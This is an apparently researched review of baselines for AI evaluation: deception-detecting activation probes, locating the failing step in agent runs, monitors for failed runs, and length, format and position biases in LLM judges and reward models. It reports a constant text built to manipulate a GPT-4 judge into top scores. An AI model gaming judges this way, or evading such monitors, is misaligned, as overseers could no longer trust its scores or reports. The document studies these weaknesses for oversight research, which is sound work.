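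At a threshold where 1% of harmless steps raise a false alarm, the best probe for each agent caught more of the steps after the deception began than any alternative did. The gap was largest on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, where the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than Kimi K3. The AUCs on SHADE-Arena were closer, and the probes scored higher on two of the three largest models. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many with too many false alarms for practical use, so the result at 1% matters more to someone who has to investigate each alarm.

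This is some of the better evidence that activations add something to the text, since the probes beat a capable reader at a realistic threshold. But the comparison favors the probes, because picking the best of several for each agent raises their score and the full training set had 152,980 labeled examples. A text classifier trained on the same examples would show how much of the lead comes from the activations and how much from the training.

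## Finding the step at which an AI agent failed

When an AI agent fails a task, an overseer needs to know at which step the run went wrong. Identifying that step is called *step attribution*. A step is usually one message or one tool call, and a single run can have more than a hundred. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains why step attribution is hard. An agent can make a bad decision early and carry on normally until the consequences appear many steps later, whereas an ordinary program stops with an error message at the point of failure.

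Because the answer is a position in the run, the natural trivial baselines for this task are rules that always name the same position.

### How benchmarks choose the correct step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that much of this research uses, contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Its "algorithm-generated" part has 126 runs from a system called CaptainAgent, none longer than 10 steps. Its "hand-crafted" part has 58 runs from another system, Magentic-One, which average 52 steps and reach 130. The gold label is the *decisive step*, which Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, define as follows:

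t* = the earliest step t such that correcting step t, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success

Annotators chose these steps by reading the logs, so nobody confirmed that correcting them would have saved the run.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to mathematics. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions written by 12 language models and had experts mark the first wrong step, if there was one. They chose the first error because steps after an error are hard to judge. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2, the algebra that follows may be valid but rest on a false value. Three experts labeled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. On flawed solutions to the hardest problems, the first three agreed only 47.8% of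 the time.

ProcessBench's main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. A constant answer scores zero, because "no error" is wrong for every flawed solution and "step 2" is wrong for every correct one. However, a model can still pick the right step by luck. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that picked the step labeled as wrong in a problem about handshakes, but then changed the answer to 22, when the correct answer was 12. The paper therefore also requires a correction that leads to a valid solution.

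### Why the last step was usually right

Naagarajan and Streif built a set of failed runs from τ-bench's airline and retail customer-service tasks. Their attribution method reads the agent's activations just before each step, compares them with activations from successful runs, and names the step that differs most. They compared it with a rule that always names the last step:

| Agent and task | Failed runs | One-step runs | Random step | Activation method | Always the last step |
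|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 0 | 14% | 31% | 67% |
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 14 | 50% | 53% | 88% |
| Llama 8B, retail | 110 | 13 | 31% | 12% | 96% |

The one-step runs inflate the activation method's accuracy, because any method gets them right. On the retail task, the method named the right step in 12% of the 110 runs, or about 13, and 13 of the runs had only one step. It therefore seems to have found the labeled step in none of the 97 longer runs. On the airline task with the smaller Llama, it did barely better than a random choice.

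The last-step rule does so well because of how Naagarajan and Streif defined the labels. In τ-bench, the final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded, so a computer can replay a run and check after each step whether the goal can still be reached. A change that puts the goal out of reach is the decisive step. But most of the agents gave up without making such a change. In one run, the agent thought about the request, looked up the customer's details, thought again and transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation. None of these steps made success impossible. For such runs, Naagarajan and Streif by convention label the transfer to a human as the decisive step or, if there was none, the last tool call. Both tend to come at the end of the run.

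In a larger set of 596 failures, replay identified a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. Naagarajan and Streif then scored fixed-position rules on 38 failures with a replay-verified decisive step. The best rule was right 44.2% of the time, against 42.5% for a random choice, so its advantage over chance almost disappeared, although the confidence interval runs from 28.9% to 60.5%. Random choice does so well because these runs are very short, which also makes them a weak test of any attribution method.

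Naagarajan and Streif state that fixed-position rules do best where few failures have a verified decisive step, but their figures fit this only loosely. About a quarter of the airline failures had such a step for Llama 70B, and about the same share did for a Qwen model, yet the last-step rule was right 67% of the time for Llama and 15% for Qwen. They attribute Qwen's low figure to its taking more harmful actions. But they count at most 15 of these actions in 47 failures, so most of Qwen's labels must also come from the convention. The rule probably did worse on Qwen because Qwen often kept talking after its last tool call, which would put the label before the end of the run.

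Language models acting as judges also did worse than the last-step rule, partly because they used a different definition of the failed step. In the 32 Llama 70B runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps 18 times and the labeled step only 6 times. It seems to have looked for an early root cause, which may be more useful to an engineer than the moment when the agent gave up. The difference in definition explains much of the low score of another judge, a Mistral model. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that the labeled step for an agent that gives up is the one where it does so, its accuracy on the Llama 8B airline runs rose from 41% to 85%, close to the rule's 88%. On the Llama 70B runs, it rose from 5% to 31%, still far below the rule's 67%.

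### A correction for position

Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction that needs only the length of each run, its gold label and the method's answers:

1. Score three rules that ignore the content: always name the first step, always the middle one, and always the last one.
2. Choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half. Repeat this over many random splits and average the results.
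3. Compute the method's lift over that rule, resample the runs to get a confidence interval, and run a permutation test, which randomly swaps the method's and the rule's results on each run to see how often chance alone gives such a large difference.
4. When testing several methods or datasets, adjust for the number of comparisons.

The second step is there because the best of three rules on a small dataset leads partly by luck. Choosing and scoring the rule on the same runs would overstate the baseline and make the method look worse than it is. In practice the effect was small, averaging 0.011 over seven datasets with a maximum of 0.046, and correcting it never changed the sign of a method's lift.

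The procedure uses lift as its main score because skill scores become extreme when the baseline is almost perfect. On the retail task, the activation method's lift is −0.85. The last-step rule scores only about 0.04 below the maximum, so the method's skill score is −23.3, and it would change greatly if the rule got a few more answers right.

A positive lift shows only that a method uses information the three rules lack. Naagarajan and Streif also tried every fixed step number on Who&When. On held-out data from the algorithm-generated runs, always naming the second step was right 26.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the best of the original three rules. GPT-4o scored 30.2% on the algorithm-generated runs. That is about 14 points above the always-first rule, which scores 15.9% on the full set, but only 4 points above the second-step rule. Both rules ignore the content of the run, so the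 smaller lift is the fairer estimate of what GPT-4o gained by reading it.

### Which methods beat the fixed-position rules

Naagarajan and Streif examined 14 datasets from five benchmarks and tested 30 pairs of a method and its matching baseline. After adjustment for the number of tests, six pairs showed a significant gain, and all six were language models judging ProcessBench solutions. The table gives accuracy on 200 flawed solutions from each part of the benchmark:

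| Problems | Best of the three rules | Qwen 7B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 19.3% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| MATH | 18.9% | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 18.4% | 32.0% | 27.5% |
| Omni-MATH | 22.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

Mistral's gains on the two hardest sets disappeared after the adjustment. These results show that the adjustment can detect real skill. First errors in ProcessBench often occur early, but not consistently enough for the three rules to do much better than a random choice.

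None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran on agents' logs was among the six. Several published systems do better, so attribution there is not ruled out. The researchers could not rerun these systems, so they applied the correction to the reported accuracies on Who&When. AgenTracer trained a model on failures whose causes were known from replay or from planted errors. RAFFLES has one language model propose a step and others check the reasoning. CHIEF builds a graph of causes, and CORRECT looks up patterns from earlier errors.

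| System | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three rules | 15.9% (first step) | 12.1% (last step) |
| Best method in the original Who&When paper | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 17.2% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | | 29.3% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |

On the algorithm-generated runs, CORRECT, AgenTracer and RAFFLES clearly beat the always-first rule and would also beat the second-step rule. On the hand-crafted runs, only CHIEF and RAFFLES clearly beat the last-step rule. The best method in the original paper did not clearly beat the baseline on either set of runs. Reported accuracies on the algorithm-generated runs range from 12.5%, which is below the always-first rule, to about three times that rule's score, so knowing only that a method was tested on Who&When gives little indication of whether it works.

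### Methods that assume errors come early

Some newer methods build a positional prior into their predictions. StepFinder, the system of Zhu and colleagues, is a small neural network that gives each step a suspicion score from its content and from how abruptly the run changes there. It then adds a multiple of

b(t) = −(t − 1)/(T − 1)

where T is the number of steps. The term is 0 for the first step and −1 for the last, so later steps need stronger evidence. Removing it lowered accuracy from 29.6% to 27.0% on the algorithm-generated runs and from 23.0% to 20.1% on the hand-crafted ones. That is a difference of about three runs out of 126 and two out of 58.

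If errors usually come early, a good method should use that fact, just as a gaze model needs the right center bias to do well on information gain. But the null model then needs an equally good prior. The paper compares StepFinder with a random choice of step, which scored 15.1% on the algorithm-generated runs. StepFinder beat that by 14.5 points, but it beat the second-step rule, which scored 26.0%, by only 3.6 points, or four or five runs. Three standard sequence models in the same comparison scored 23.3% to 24.9%, above a random choice but below the second-step rule. StepFinder's lead on the hand-crafted runs is more convincing, at almost 10 points over the best fixed step number.

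A prompt can also contain a positional prior. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its judge to prefer the earliest step when several candidates look similar. The instruction matches the definition of the decisive step, but some of the judge's accuracy may come from this tie-break.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tested directly whether their method did more than favor early steps. They start from the observation that an early mistake can look harmless while the steps that inherit it look much worse, as when a wrong click leads to a long series of failed recoveries. Their method, SOAP, first scores each step separately from a language model's activations. It then passes suspicion from later steps back to the earlier ones they draw on, as measured by the model's attention. The control keeps the same initial scores but replaces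 this second stage with a penalty that grows with a step's position:

| Second stage | Who&When, algorithm-generated | CORRECT-Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| Penalty for later steps | 40.7% | 61.6% |
| Attention | 47.6% | 61.8% |

The penalty is a good null model for the second stage because it shifts blame to earlier steps without using the dependencies between steps. On Who&When, adding attention to the penalty gained 7 points, so SOAP's accuracy there came not only from favoring early steps. On CORRECT-Error, a larger set of 2,226 failed runs, adding attention gained almost nothing. The Who&When result also rests on few runs. Half were used to fit SOAP and choose its settings, which left 63 for each test, so 7 points is about four runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tried always naming the longest step, which was right only 8% to 20% of the time on Who&When and a second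 benchmark.

### Causing the failure to get the label

By causing a failure themselves, researchers can label the step where a run went wrong without relying on an annotator's opinion. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects one error and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that the injected error caused to fail. It contains 12,326 such runs, covering 18 kinds of error and tasks from 26 other benchmarks.

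*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader of a finished log can't tell whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. To find out, a researcher has to restore the agent's situation at that step, change one thing and run the agent again. But the paper points out that neither *Who&When Pro* nor other methods that rerun the agent this way report a measurement of how faithfully they restored the situation.

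In one experiment, they saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each state five times and continued with a fixed sequence of actions. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring that as well removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final grade, and the experiment involved no language model, so the effect on real attribution labels is unknown.

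Randomness could also produce wrong labels more directly. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time from some point in a run, one continuation in five will fail even without an injected error. Repeating the continuation with and without the error would show how much of the failure rate the error explains. The designers also choose where to inject errors, so a benchmark of this type can still have a strong positional prior even if its labels are accurate.

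### Runs without a single decisive step

Three reasonable definitions of the decisive step disagree about the four-step run in which the agent looked up a customer's details and then gave up. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step could be the first one, since a better decision there might have led to success. Under the replay definition, no step is decisive, because success remained possible throughout. In the τ-bench labels, the decisive step comes at the end.

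Many runs also contain several mistakes. In TRAIL, a benchmark of 143 real agent logs, 81.1% of the logs have more than one marked error, and the average is four. A test that accepts only one error per log can mark a correct diagnosis as wrong. GPT-4o never named the exact labeled step on TRAIL, but it came within two steps on 18% of the logs.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that analysts can reasonably blame different steps, and introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that accepts several answers. It also concludes that earlier evidence of language models struggling with attribution came largely from the benchmarks' limitations. The Mistral judge's results support this, because its accuracy doubled on one set of runs once it had the labeling convention. But accepting more answers also makes it easier to guess correctly. If four steps of a ten-step run count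 as correct, a random choice is right 40% of the time, so the null model needs rescoring under the new rules.

### Detecting failed runs by their length

Before asking where a run failed, an overseer has to know that it failed. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on 660 τ-bench runs, of which only 64 succeeded. Their detector again measures how far the activations at each step lie from those of successful runs, and the run's score is the largest of these distances. It needs no examples of failure. These are the AUCs:

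| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Meaning of the text, compared with successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Counting steps gives an AUC of 0.716 because failing airline agents tended to work longer before giving up. Using the activations gives 0.787, which is 0.287 better than guessing but only 0.071 better than counting steps. Nearly all of that 0.071 lead comes from the retail runs. On the airline runs, the lead is only 0.014.

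Some of the detector's success may also come from length. A run's score is the maximum over its steps, so a longer run has more chances to produce a high value even if all of its steps are normal. When Naagarajan and Streif statistically removed the effect of transcript length, the AUC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. This is still well above 0.5, so the activations carry some information that transcript length does not. But the adjustment used text length, the weaker of the two length baselines. Removing the effect of the number of steps as well would be a stricter test.

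A Mistral judge that read the transcripts did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.433, and labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Judging these runs is difficult because success depends on the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one.

Failures are usually much rarer in practice, which changes what an alarm means. A version of the detector that combines activations, tool errors and the text caught 63.2% of failures at a threshold where 10% of successful runs also raised an alarm. For 1,000 runs, this gives:

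| Share of runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 of 50 | 95 | 25% |
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 99 | 6% |

A flagged run is still five or six times as likely to be a failure as a run picked at random. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the detector to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace the review. At this threshold, the detector would miss more than a third of the failures. Failures that leave no trace in the tools' error messages are even harder to detect. On a subset with no tool errors, the activations reached an AUC of only 0.624, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 0.523, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

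## Length, order and constant answers when language models act as judges

The judges in the previous section read one agent's log at a time. More often, a language model judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one or, in some setups, declares a tie. Researchers use these verdicts to rank models, and some proposals for AI oversight depend on them. In debate, for instance, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, rated debaters higher when they were told to write longer arguments.

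AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark of this kind, has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The *win rate* is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. A null model here is a program that writes answers without using the instruction.

A *reward model* gives each answer a separate numerical score. Developers train it on pairs in which people preferred one answer, then use its scores to train language models. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, so random guessing scores 50%. The null model here is a judging rule that ignores the answers' content, such as "pick the longer one".

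### Win rates at equal length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. These are the win rates before and after a correction for length:

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Standard, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
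| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its standard win rate is 50% by definition. One sentence in the prompt changed that rate by 41 percentage points.

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference:

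P(m beats b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

Here m is the tested model and b is the baseline. The first term is the difference in their general quality. In the second term, Δ is the length of m's answer minus that of b's, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts little more than a large one. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

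Suppose a model has a quality term of −0.4, φ is 1, and its answers to two questions are each one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76:

| | Instruction term | Sum of all terms | Predicted win | Sum without length | Predicted win at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | +0.5 | 0.86 | 70% | 0.10 | 52% |
| Question 2 | −0.5 | −0.14 | 47% | −0.90 | 29% |
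| Mean | | | 58% | | 41% |

The model appeared to beat the baseline only because it wrote more. On the real leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places, and a Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer, fell 8.

The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The voters may also favor longer answers, so agreement with them does not prove that a score is fair.

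The regression also creates a new weakness, because it can attribute a model's losses to length if a developer cuts the model's bad answers down to a few characters. Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, and the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

### When the longer answer is better

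Length-controlled win rates are adjusted so that an answer gets no credit for being longer. This adjustment can also remove credit for real quality, because an answer that covers more of what the user needs usually takes more words. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) therefore splits the win rate into the amount of information in an answer and qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness. It compares answers with references of similar length instead of adjusting the scores afterwards.

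Exam grading supports the objection. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models grade answers to 24 open-ended questions, mostly against official solutions. Among answers to the same question, length correlated with the score at 0.60 to 0.74, because fuller answers earned more points. But models that generally wrote longer answers gained no advantage. Correcting scores for length on the basis of the correlation alone would have taken points from good answers.

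Sometimes length and quality are too closely linked in the data to tell apart. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practicing lawyers' preferences matched the intended order in 66.9% of their comparisons. Always choosing the longer document matched it in 99.3% of pairs, so a judge that only counted words would appear to beat the lawyers by about 32 percentage points.

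To separate the two, researchers can change the length and keep the content the same. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length and let five judges choose either version or declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. Another set of pairs differed only in formatting, with one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other one:

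| Judge | Longer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

When the shorter version was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. So Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded padding as well as completeness, while Claude and GPT-4o mostly rewarded completeness. A single length correction would therefore be wrong for some judges.

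Markdown had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown answer 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of these judges overvalue formatting.

A larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict. It tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of answers that people had compared. The correlation was at most 0.010. It was 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B, although Soumik found that the same model strongly preferred padded answers. The two results are compatible because MT-Bench answers also differ in quality,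 and the correlation mixes the effects of quality and length. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions and warn against generalizing. Soumik's pairs are better evidence about padding because only the length changes.

### Swapping the two answers

A judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges of the time favored the first answer. To measure the effect, researchers show each pair in both orders and count how often the judge changes its preferred answer. The flip rates vary widely:

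| Judges | Test | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 16 judges, including 2026 frontier models | MT-Bench | 9% (median) |
| The same 16 | JudgeBench | 17% (median) |
| Four small open models | MT-Bench | 17–38% |
| The same four | JudgeBench | 32–50% |
| Three small or low-cost models | SAGE | 25–76% |

The top two rows come from Norman and colleagues, the next two from *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), and the last from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). JudgeBench pairs have an objectively correct answer and are harder to judge. Shaik and colleagues also reran the judges on 100 pairs in the same order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order changed 19 to 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the judge, so the flips were not random variation.

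A judge can flip often without favoring either position overall, if some flips favor the first answer and others the second. Norman and colleagues also measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 when it saw the same pairs again. High repeatability is weak evidence of good judgment, since a rule that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable.

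The bias also depends on the task. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split. On SummEval, a collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which the model's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on only one.

The usual remedy for order bias is to average the verdicts from both orders. Suppose a judge prefers answer A with probability 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, which removes a bonus of 0.1 for coming first. After averaging, a rule that always picks the first answer gets exactly 50%, as a null model should.

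When a judge's verdict flips with the order of the answers, averaging the two verdicts produces a tie and can't reveal which answer is better. On such pairs, Shaik and colleagues' judges chose the correct answer 47% to 51% of the time in the original order, about the same as chance. A tie is reasonable when the answers are equally good, and *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4 contradicted itself more often when the answers were close in quality. But a tie is wrong when one answer is clearly better. Soumik found that declaring a tie after conflicting verdicts lowered accuracy on a set of adversarial pairs of this kind.

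Averaging over both orders also doesn't remove shortcuts based on the answer itself, such as always picking the longer answer or the one with more bullet points, because these give the same verdict in either order. Some random variation can also remain. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two commercially hosted judges at their most deterministic setting and found that verdicts on individual items still changed. The same model won overall in all ten reruns and in both orders, but it was from a stronger tier than its opponent, so a closer contest might have had a less stable winner.

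Judging every pair in both orders doubles the computation. Shaik and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a judge's activations on one order, whether its verdict would flip when the answers were swapped. The probes reached AUCs of 0.62 to 0.85. A baseline that used only the judge's confidence, its choice and the answers' lengths reached 0.51 to 0.78, so the activations added 0.06 to 0.11.

### A constant text with a top score

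Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program that answered every question with the same irrelevant text. A GPT-4 judge gave it top-ranked scores on three benchmarks: a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

This program is strictly a null model, because its output doesn't depend on the question. It won because its designers wrote the text to manipulate the judge, whereas a constant forecast of "no tornado" would have beaten Finley's accuracy because tornadoes were rare. Ordinary constant texts, including ones containing self-praise, won less than 1% of the time. The result shows that a high score alone isn't proof that a model answered the questions, and that correcting for length doesn't protect against deliberate manipulation. It doesn't show that honest models on these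 leaderboards gave empty answers.

Benchmark designers often test a judge with an answer that should score zero. Lin included an empty answer sheet, which scored zero in all 432 gradings, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. Such checks help catch accidental errors, but the AlpacaEval judge would have passed a similar one, since it rejected the ordinary constant texts. Zheng and colleagues call for dedicated safeguards against cheating. A person reading a sample of the winning answers would also have spotted the text used to cheat, whatever its score.

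### Length and format in reward-model benchmarks

A benchmark for reward models needs to report the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer. In the test set of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the preferred answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs, so this rule has 58% accuracy. A reward model with 70% accuracy on this set would have a skill score of 0.40 against guessing but only 0.29 against the rule.

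In the math part of RewardBench, the correct solutions tend to be shorter than the incorrect ones. *AceMath* (2024) reports that people wrote the correct solutions, concisely, and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. Reward models exceed 95% accuracy there. On RewardMATH, where GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions and each competes with nine incorrect ones, most score about 30% or less. Part of that drop comes from having ten candidates instead of two, which lowers chance from 50% to 10%. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, accuracy still falls from 0.90 to about 0.22, though the incorrect solutions on RewardMATH may also be harder to detect.

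RewardBench also has an order shortcut if researchers use it to test judges that see both answers together. The data list the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues randomized the order to prevent this. The order doesn't affect reward models that score each answer separately.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* so that favoring a particular style gives a reward model no overall advantage. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect answers, each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same error.

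Every correct style meets every incorrect style, which gives nine comparisons. A rule that always prefers the more elaborate style, and guesses when the styles match, would score:

| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: concise | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct: detailed | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Correct: markdown | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The average is 50%, the same as guessing. The three lower-left cells make up the "Easy" score and the three upper-right cells the "Hard" score, so a large gap between the two shows that a model relies on style. One of the best reward models of 2024 averaged 70.1% over the whole benchmark but 46.6% on Hard.

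*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists, with five reward models averaging 52.5% on Hard. On real votes in which people had preferred the shorter, plainer answer, the models scored only 20% to 51%. Editing the models to rely less on features such as length raised their scores on these votes by 18 points on average. But always choosing the shorter, plainer answer would score 100% on these votes, so some of the gain could come from a new bias toward short answers. Testing the edited models on votes for longer answers as well would show whether they had overcorrected.

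Other shortcuts are harder to plan for. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, for simple rules that predict the preferred answer. It found rules about length, lists or markdown in several of the six parts. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it occurred. None of 95 candidate rules worked in the part on following precise instructions. The search did not involve a reward model, so it doesn't show whether models use these shortcuts. An apologetic refusal may also be the correct response to a harmful request, in which case a reward model should prefer it.

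*DynaCF* (2026) gives a way to test whether a particular model's preference depends on length and formatting, which is to neutralize these features in both answers and check whether the model still prefers the same one. If it does, the preference did not depend on those features, even if the preferred answer was originally longer.

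## How to build a null model for a benchmark

The hypothesis-only classifier, the average lesion and the rule that always names the last step look like separate inventions, but a benchmark designer can arrive at all of them in three steps:

1. State the ability that a high score is supposed to show.
2. List everything else that could earn points.
3. Build a predictor that keeps everything on the list and lacks the ability.

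The description of the ability has to be specific enough to show what to remove from the input. If the ability is "compares two sentences", one of the sentences can be removed, but "understands language" is too vague to show what to remove.

The list should include how the data were generated, which is easy to overlook. In the τ-bench runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, a language model played the customer, and a monitor's apparent skill depended partly on which model it was. The monitor, which compared the text of each run with successful runs, had an AUC of 0.805 when GPT-4o wrote the customer's lines and 0.547 when a local open model wrote them.

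A possible objection can also suggest a null model to add to the list. Someone might object that Naagarajan and Streif's activation-based detector merely recognizes agents that give up, so Naagarajan and Streif built a second detector that looks only for give-up phrases. The second detector's AUC was 0.594, too low to explain the first detector's result.

The last step can remove too much. Random guessing removes the ability being tested, but it also removes the position, length and frequency information that a good null model keeps.

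### What to withhold

Null models differ in what they withhold, and this determines which claims they can test:

| The null lacks | Example | A win over it shows that | It can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item's content | Always name the last step | The method uses more than that rule | What else the method uses |
| Part of the input | Hypothesis without premise | The score depends partly on the missing part | That the method combines the parts as intended |
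| Learning | Dictionary of random directions | Training contributed to the score | That the model uses what the method found |
| The link between input and label | Shuffled labels | The inputs carry some information about the labels | Which information |

Rules that ignore content are the easiest to test, since most need only the gold labels and the length of each item. But they cover only the regularities that someone thought to write down.

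To build a null that withholds part of the input, the designer removes that part from the training and test items and trains a new model on what remains. If the null scores well, the benchmark has a shortcut. A low score is harder to interpret. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows why with two altered versions of the inference dataset SNLI. In one, every example appears three times, once with each label, and the label itself replaces the premise. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis can't beat chance on this dataset, but one that also reads the premise can score 100% without any inference.

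A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so the other version splits the label between the two sentences by giving each a code letter. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Other pairs reuse the same letters, so neither letter reveals the label by itself. The premise-only and hypothesis-only nulls therefore both fail, even though the dataset is trivial to solve from the pair of letters.

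Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had been getting wrong. For example, adding "camera" changed its answer for "The young boy is crying" from entailment to contradiction, apparently because children in the training data smile at cameras.

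A null model without learning keeps the method's structure but replaces its trained parts with random ones, as Korznikov and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders. The designer has to decide which parts to randomize, and the dead-salmon experiments below show how much that choice matters.

Shuffled labels are the easiest null to misread. They test the hypothesis that the inputs and labels are independent, according to *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017). A shortcut also links inputs to labels, so a classifier that relies entirely on a shortcut will beat ordinary shuffled labels.

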